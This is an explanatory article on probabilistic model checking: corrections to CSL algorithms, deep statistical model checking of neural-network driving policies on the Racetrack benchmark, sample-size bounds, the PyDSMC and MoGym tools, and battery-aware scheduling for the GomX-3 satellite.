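The algorithms of 2000 and 2003 handle until formulas with two parts, whereas the original CSL also allowed longer chains. Biologists would like to use longer chains to study oscillations, for example to calculate how likely a substance's concentration is to go from high to medium to low and back again within certain times.

Aziz and colleagues had given an algorithm for such chains, but in 2011 David Jansen showed that it can produce wrong results. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the error with a system that passes through five states labelled f1, f2, f1, f2 and f3. The requirement is that the system stays in f1-states, then in f2-states, and then reaches f3, all within one time unit. The correct probability is 0, because the system always returns to f1 after its first f2-state. The algorithm ignored the order and checked only that the system was in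 an f1-state or an f2-state before reaching f3.

Zhang, Jansen, Flemming Nielson and Hermanns solved this by recording the current stage in each state. A run that goes back to an earlier stage enters a frozen state and no longer counts. For a chain with k parts, the model becomes at most about k times as large, and uniformisation can then compute the probability. The original algorithm could split the formula into as many as (k − 1)^(k − 1) pieces, or 256 when k is 5.

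They also made a small correction to the 2003 paper, which had not distinguished between time intervals that include the starting moment and those that begin just after it. The difference matters if the system is already in a goal state at the start. Yang Gao and Ming Xu found an error in an early version of one of the main theorems in the later work.

### Recognition and present use

The concurrency theory conference CONCUR 2022 gave Baier, Katoen and Hermanns a Test-of-Time Award for their 1999 paper. The jury described the paper's algorithm as the first symbolic one for systems that combine probability with real time. A symbolic algorithm works on a compressed description of the model instead of a list of its states. E⊢MC² did not use this technique because its developers first wanted to study the numerical methods separately.

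The 2003 paper won the 2023 Jean-Claude Laprie Award in Dependable Computing. According to IFIP Working Group 10.4's *Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns, and Katoen Win the 2023 Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (2023), the paper provided a theoretical foundation for several model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. The group adds that the European Space Agency has used the approach to evaluate the dependability of space systems, and BMW to evaluate designs for autonomous driving. Saarland Informatics Campus also claims uses in safety-critical infrastructure such as nuclear power plants. Neither announcement names a particular plant, spacecraft or car, or explains what an engineer changed as a result.

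Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 papers on applications from PRISM's bibliography. In one early study, researchers checked two airbag designs against safety standards and identified the exact causes of the violations. Another study, on circuits that tolerate faulty components, revealed a flaw in an earlier analysis of the same design. Researchers also use CSL in biology to answer questions such as how likely a disease is to infect more than 10% of a population within two weeks.

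Kwiatkowska and colleagues regard PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset, which Hermanns helped to develop, as mature general-purpose tools. They also see a clear shift from checking finished designs towards calculating a policy that meets a requirement, usually with an MDP. In one sea trial, underwater vehicles collecting data from sensors performed better with such policies than with hand-designed ones.

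They list components that use machine learning among the challenges. One recent framework includes the uncertainty of a deep-learning perception system in the model of the whole machine. Its developers have applied it to mobile robots and to a system that manages the driver's attentiveness in cars with shared control.

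## Testing neural networks that make a system's decisions

A neural network that steers a vehicle makes many decisions on a single trip, and chance affects what follows from each one. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), Gros, Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz proposed a way to test such a network as part of the whole system. They extended the work and gave the full account in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022).

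Hermanns and his coauthors argue that most methods for verifying neural networks examine one input and one output at a time. Such a method might prove that a network still recognises a stop sign after a few pixels change. But the safety of a car trip depends on the whole sequence of decisions. If a network makes a fatal mistake in one decision out of a thousand, a trip with a hundred decisions has about a 9.5% chance of ending badly (1 − 0.999^100). Many poor decisions, however, are harmless because the next one corrects them, so an analyst cannot calculate a trip's risk from the error rate alone.

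The 2022 paper describes the verification of whole systems as largely unexplored, though it lists a few earlier attempts. One group built the complete Markov chain that results from a network's decisions and checked it with standard algorithms. That approach suffers from state-space explosion, which Gros and colleagues avoid by using simulation.

### From one decision to a probability

Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) needs an MDP and a trained network that acts as its policy. The example throughout is Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that AI researchers use as a benchmark. A car has to cross a grid from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. Its state consists of its position and its velocity, and each of the nine actions changes the horizontal and vertical velocity by −1, 0 or 1. The road is slippery, so an action sometimes fails and the velocity stays the same. A simulated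 run goes as follows:

1. The simulator passes the current state to the network. Suppose the car is at (5, 3) and moves two cells to the right per step.
2. The network returns an action, for example to accelerate upwards by 1.
3. Chance picks the next state. If actions fail with probability 20%, the car moves to (7, 4) with probability 0.8 and to (7, 3) with probability 0.2.
4. The simulator repeats these steps until the car reaches the goal, crashes or has made 10,000 steps.

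Because the network makes every choice the MDP leaves open, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and ordinary statistical model checking applies. The fraction of simulated runs that reach the goal estimates the probability of reaching it. The simulator stores only the current state, however many states the model has, and treats the network as a black box.

A network can return an action that the MDP does not allow in the current state. When this happens, Gros and colleagues send the run to an extra "stalled" state that it never leaves, so the run counts as a failure to reach the goal. Using the network's highest-ranked allowed action instead would hide a fault that the analyst wants to find.

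They added DSMC to modes, the statistical model checker in the Modest Toolset. The models are written in JANI, a file format for networks of interacting automata that several model checkers can read. In the Racetrack model, one automaton moves the car and another checks for collisions, and they synchronise on shared actions, much as the components of an IMC do. An analyst can give the same file to mcsta, the toolset's exhaustive model checker, which calculates the best probability any policy could achieve.

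Many statistical model checkers accept models that leave some choices open, but they make those choices uniformly at random. On Racetrack, a car that drives at random reaches the goal with probability below 0.1 from almost everywhere, so simulating it doesn't show how well a trained neural network drives.

### How many runs are enough

Each run either succeeds or fails, like the toss of a biased coin. In 1959 Okamoto proved a bound that gives a sufficient number of runs k, whatever the true probability is:

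k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of a larger error. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Then ln 40 ≈ 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough. This number does not depend on the size of the model. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs.

The bound requires more runs than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper-Pearson method, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. The worst case is a true probability p of 1/2, because the variance of a single run, p(1 − p), is largest there. At p = 0.05 the variance is about a fifth as large, so roughly a fifth of the runs would be enough. An adaptive method makes use of this by deciding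 from the early runs how many more it needs.

A poorly designed adaptive method can stop too soon. Suppose a network reaches the goal with probability 0.98, and the program stops as soon as the results look precise enough, but not before 30 runs. There is a 0.55 probability that the first 30 runs all succeed. If they do, the textbook formula gives a variance of zero, so the program stops and reports a probability of exactly 1, which is wrong by twice the permitted error. A safer procedure uses part of the permitted δ for a rough first estimate, then calculates the number of runs needed for the worst case consistent with that estimate.

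Budde and colleagues compared the default methods of existing tools. Of ten tools that let the user specify an error, only two used a method with a proven guarantee. The earlier default in modes, an adaptive method by Chen, appeared reliable in practice but had no complete proof. The new version of modes uses the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate the number of runs in advance.

### What the Racetrack experiments found

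Gros and colleagues trained a separate network for each map using deep Q-learning, in which the network learns from practice runs, called episodes, to estimate the future reward of each action. Each network has 15 inputs, which give the car's position and velocity, its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and the distance and direction to the goal. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs. This gives it 5,769 adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards.

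They placed the car at rest in each cell of a map, ran DSMC with an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and coloured the cell by the estimated crash probability. In these 2022 results, with actions failing 20% of the time, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest map and above 0.5 on large parts of the other two. The risk generally rose with distance from the goal, but there were also local increases, such as at a left turn just before the goal on the smallest map.

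At 95% confidence, up to one cell in twenty can have an error above 0.01. Such errors hardly matter for values as far apart as 0.1 and 0.5.

In a stress test on the larger of two similar maps, the researchers raised the failure rate of actions from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. They then used mcsta to calculate the best possible result at the higher rate. The network matched it only near the goal line. Even the best policy did not always reach the goal, so without this comparison an engineer might have blamed the network for failures that no policy could avoid. The test was demanding, though, because the best policy was optimal for a 50% failure rate, while the network had been trained only at 20%.

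On the same map, the average return (the reward collected in a run, with later rewards counting for less) rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, and the overall probability of reaching the goal also rose. But in one area near the start, that probability fell below 0.25.

The starting point of the practice runs mattered even more on the ring-shaped map, where the car can go round either way. A network that practised only from the start line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, by the bottom route. From then on it kept to that route and never learned to drive in the top part of the ring. A network that practised from random points learned to drive on far more of the map.

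### Why the learning curves looked fine

Engineers usually track training with a learning curve, which here showed the average return over the last 500 episodes. An average can rise while performance in one region gets much worse. For example, if the probability of reaching the goal rises by 0.08 from nine-tenths of the starting cells and falls by 0.65 from the rest, the average still rises slightly. The curve for the network that practised from the start line also included no runs that began in the top part of the ring, so it could not show how well the network performed from there.

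The return is also not a measure of safety. Gros and colleagues gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash, and each step reduced the value of later rewards by 1%. They chose these numbers because training worked with them. With larger penalties, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones, they learned to crash quickly.

Such rewards can favour risk. Suppose a short route takes 20 steps and has a 10% chance of a crash at the last step, while a safe route takes 40 steps. With a penalty of 50, the expected return is about 70 for the short route and 68 for the safe one, so a network that maximises return should take the short route.

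### The cost of larger maps

The researchers enlarged the problem by dividing each cell of one map into up to 25 smaller ones, which raised the number of states to almost 150 million. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, but the time per starting cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because each run took more steps. Mediocre networks needed the most runs because many of their runs crashed and many succeeded, while very bad and very good networks gave more uniform results.

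The largest map has 150 × 165 = 24,750 cells, and the tests started only from cells on the track, with the car at rest. Most states involve a moving car, and the tests covered those only if a simulated run happened to pass through them, so the figure of 150 million can give a false idea of coverage. Even so, the scaling study used 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on one processor, although the runs are easy to divide among many machines.

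### Certification and repair

Gros and colleagues propose that certification authorities could use DSMC when they decide whether to approve a system with a neural network. Hermanns's Academia Europaea biography calls him "an outspoken proponent of proactive algorithmic accountability", but it does not connect this position with DSMC. The certification proposal is the closest the two papers come to making that connection.

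An authority would first need an MDP that it trusts. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) also points out that DSMC treats the network as a black box but requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem. Racetrack is defined by its model, so the model cannot be inaccurate. For a real car, somebody would have to estimate how often the road is slippery, and the result could depend on that estimate as much as the Hubble result depends on the assumed life of a gyroscope.

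The Racetrack car also knows its exact position and speed, and there is no other traffic. A network that drives by camera needs images, so the tester would have to generate a realistic image for each state of the MDP. If the generator never produced glare or fog, the test would miss any failures they cause. Gros and colleagues left camera images and incomplete information to later work.

Rare failures are a problem even with a perfect model. If a network completes 18,445 runs without a crash, the tester can be 95% confident only that the crash probability is below about 1.6 in 10,000, because (1 − 0.00016)^18,445 ≈ 0.05. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a crash. In *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* (2020), Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues added importance splitting to the model checker modes for such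 cases. This technique copies runs that come close to a failure and continues each copy separately, so that more of the simulation time goes to dangerous situations.

Gross and Spieker calculate the probability without simulation in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their method works for networks with any number of layers and neurons, but it too needs an MDP, so its results still depend on whether that model is right.

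These limits matter less for repairing a network during training, the other main use that Gros and colleagues propose. Rough probabilities are enough to show an engineer where a network drives badly, and extra practice in a weak area may help even if the model is only approximately right. The Perspicuous Computing project's web page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes a later method that runs DSMC at regular intervals during training and then gives the network more practice in the weak regions. Its developers report significant improvements in critical situations. Repair has better evidence so far than approval, because nobody in these studies used DSMC to approve a real system.

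### MoGym and PyDSMC

MoGym, which Hermanns, Gros and four co-authors released in 2022, uses one JANI model for both training and testing. It gives the model the standard programming interface that training software uses, then passes the trained network to modes for testing. Learning curves were again misleading on Racetrack. The average return was fairly steady late in training, but the probability of reaching the goal ranged from about 20% to nearly optimal across saved networks.

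The best of these networks reached the goal with probability 97.3%, and the best possible policy with 99.99%, so the network missed the goal more than a hundred times as often as that policy. Training failed altogether on two of the four models the developers tried, probably because those models had too many possible actions.

Most benchmarks for such networks are ordinary programs without a formal model. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) therefore built *PyDSMC*, a Python tool that tests a network in any program with the widely used Gymnasium interface. To provide this interface, a program has to do little more than start a new run and carry out a step. Hermanns was not a co-author of the paper.

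Their experiments point to further reasons to distrust learning curves. During training, a network deliberately tries unusual actions, and it keeps changing while the software computes the average. When the researchers stopped training at regular points and tested the network separately, the learning curve mostly lay outside the test's confidence interval. The curve also peaked at a different time from the best test result, so an engineer who followed it would have kept a worse network. The researchers found some cases in which the curve was accurate, but describe them as rare.

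Testing a network against several requirements at once can explain a poor score on one of them. In a grid world with moving obstacles, one network reached the goal in only 49% of runs, but its estimated probability of collision was 0. Its runs were also long, so the researchers concluded that it often stood still until time ran out.

That zero needs some caution because PyDSMC uses textbook confidence intervals by default, and these shrink to a single point if an event never occurs, however few runs there are. After 1,000 runs without a collision, a true probability of 0.3% would still be plausible. The tool also offers methods with a proven guarantee, but the user has to select them.

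Without a formal model, an exhaustive model checker cannot calculate the best possible policy, so the tester cannot tell an avoidable failure from an unavoidable one, as in the stress test on Racetrack. The probabilities are somewhere in the program's code instead of in a model that others can inspect. The tester can produce maps like those for Racetrack only if they can choose where a run of the program starts. The program must still be realistic, because it is itself a model of the system the network will eventually control.

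### A satellite that tested its model

Nobody can compare a crash probability on Racetrack with real crashes. Hermanns had a chance to make such a comparison with GomX-3, a three-kilogram satellite built and operated by the Danish company GomSpace. It followed a conventional schedule, without a neural network. In *Mastering operational limitations of LEO satellites*, Nies, Stenger and colleagues (2018) describe how they and Hermanns planned its work so that the battery would not run low. Below 40% charge, the satellite switches to Safe Mode and turns off everything nonessential.

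Using a simple battery model, their software first searches for the schedule that wastes the fewest opportunities for experiments and data transmission. It then checks that schedule against a more realistic model, in which only part of the charge is available at once and the rest becomes available gradually. This model also includes random variation in the load and the initial charge, and gives the probability that the battery will run too low. If the probability is too high, the software rejects the schedule and looks for another.

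| Start of schedule | Length | Predicted risk | Times in Safe Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2015 | 24 hours | 19.3% | 2 |
| 14 February 2016 | 36 hours | below 10^−50 | 0 |
| 20 March 2016 | 60 hours | about 0.003% | 0 |

Three schedules are too few to confirm the percentages, but the riskiest one did cause the trouble. The February figure is not credible as a probability for the real satellite, because the chance of an error in the model is far greater than 10^−50. The engineers found such an error during that run. The battery held more charge than predicted, which was safe, and they traced the difference to incorrect power figures.

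One remedy is to keep correcting the model with measurements. *On the Automation, Optimization, and In-Orbit Validation of Intelligent Satellite Constellation Operations* (2022) reports on a later satellite, GOMX-4A, for which scheduling software produced five 24-hour plans, four of which reached the satellite. The software updated its predictions whenever new battery readings arrived. Before the second plan, it raised its estimate of the charge by about 5%, so the satellite could do more work.
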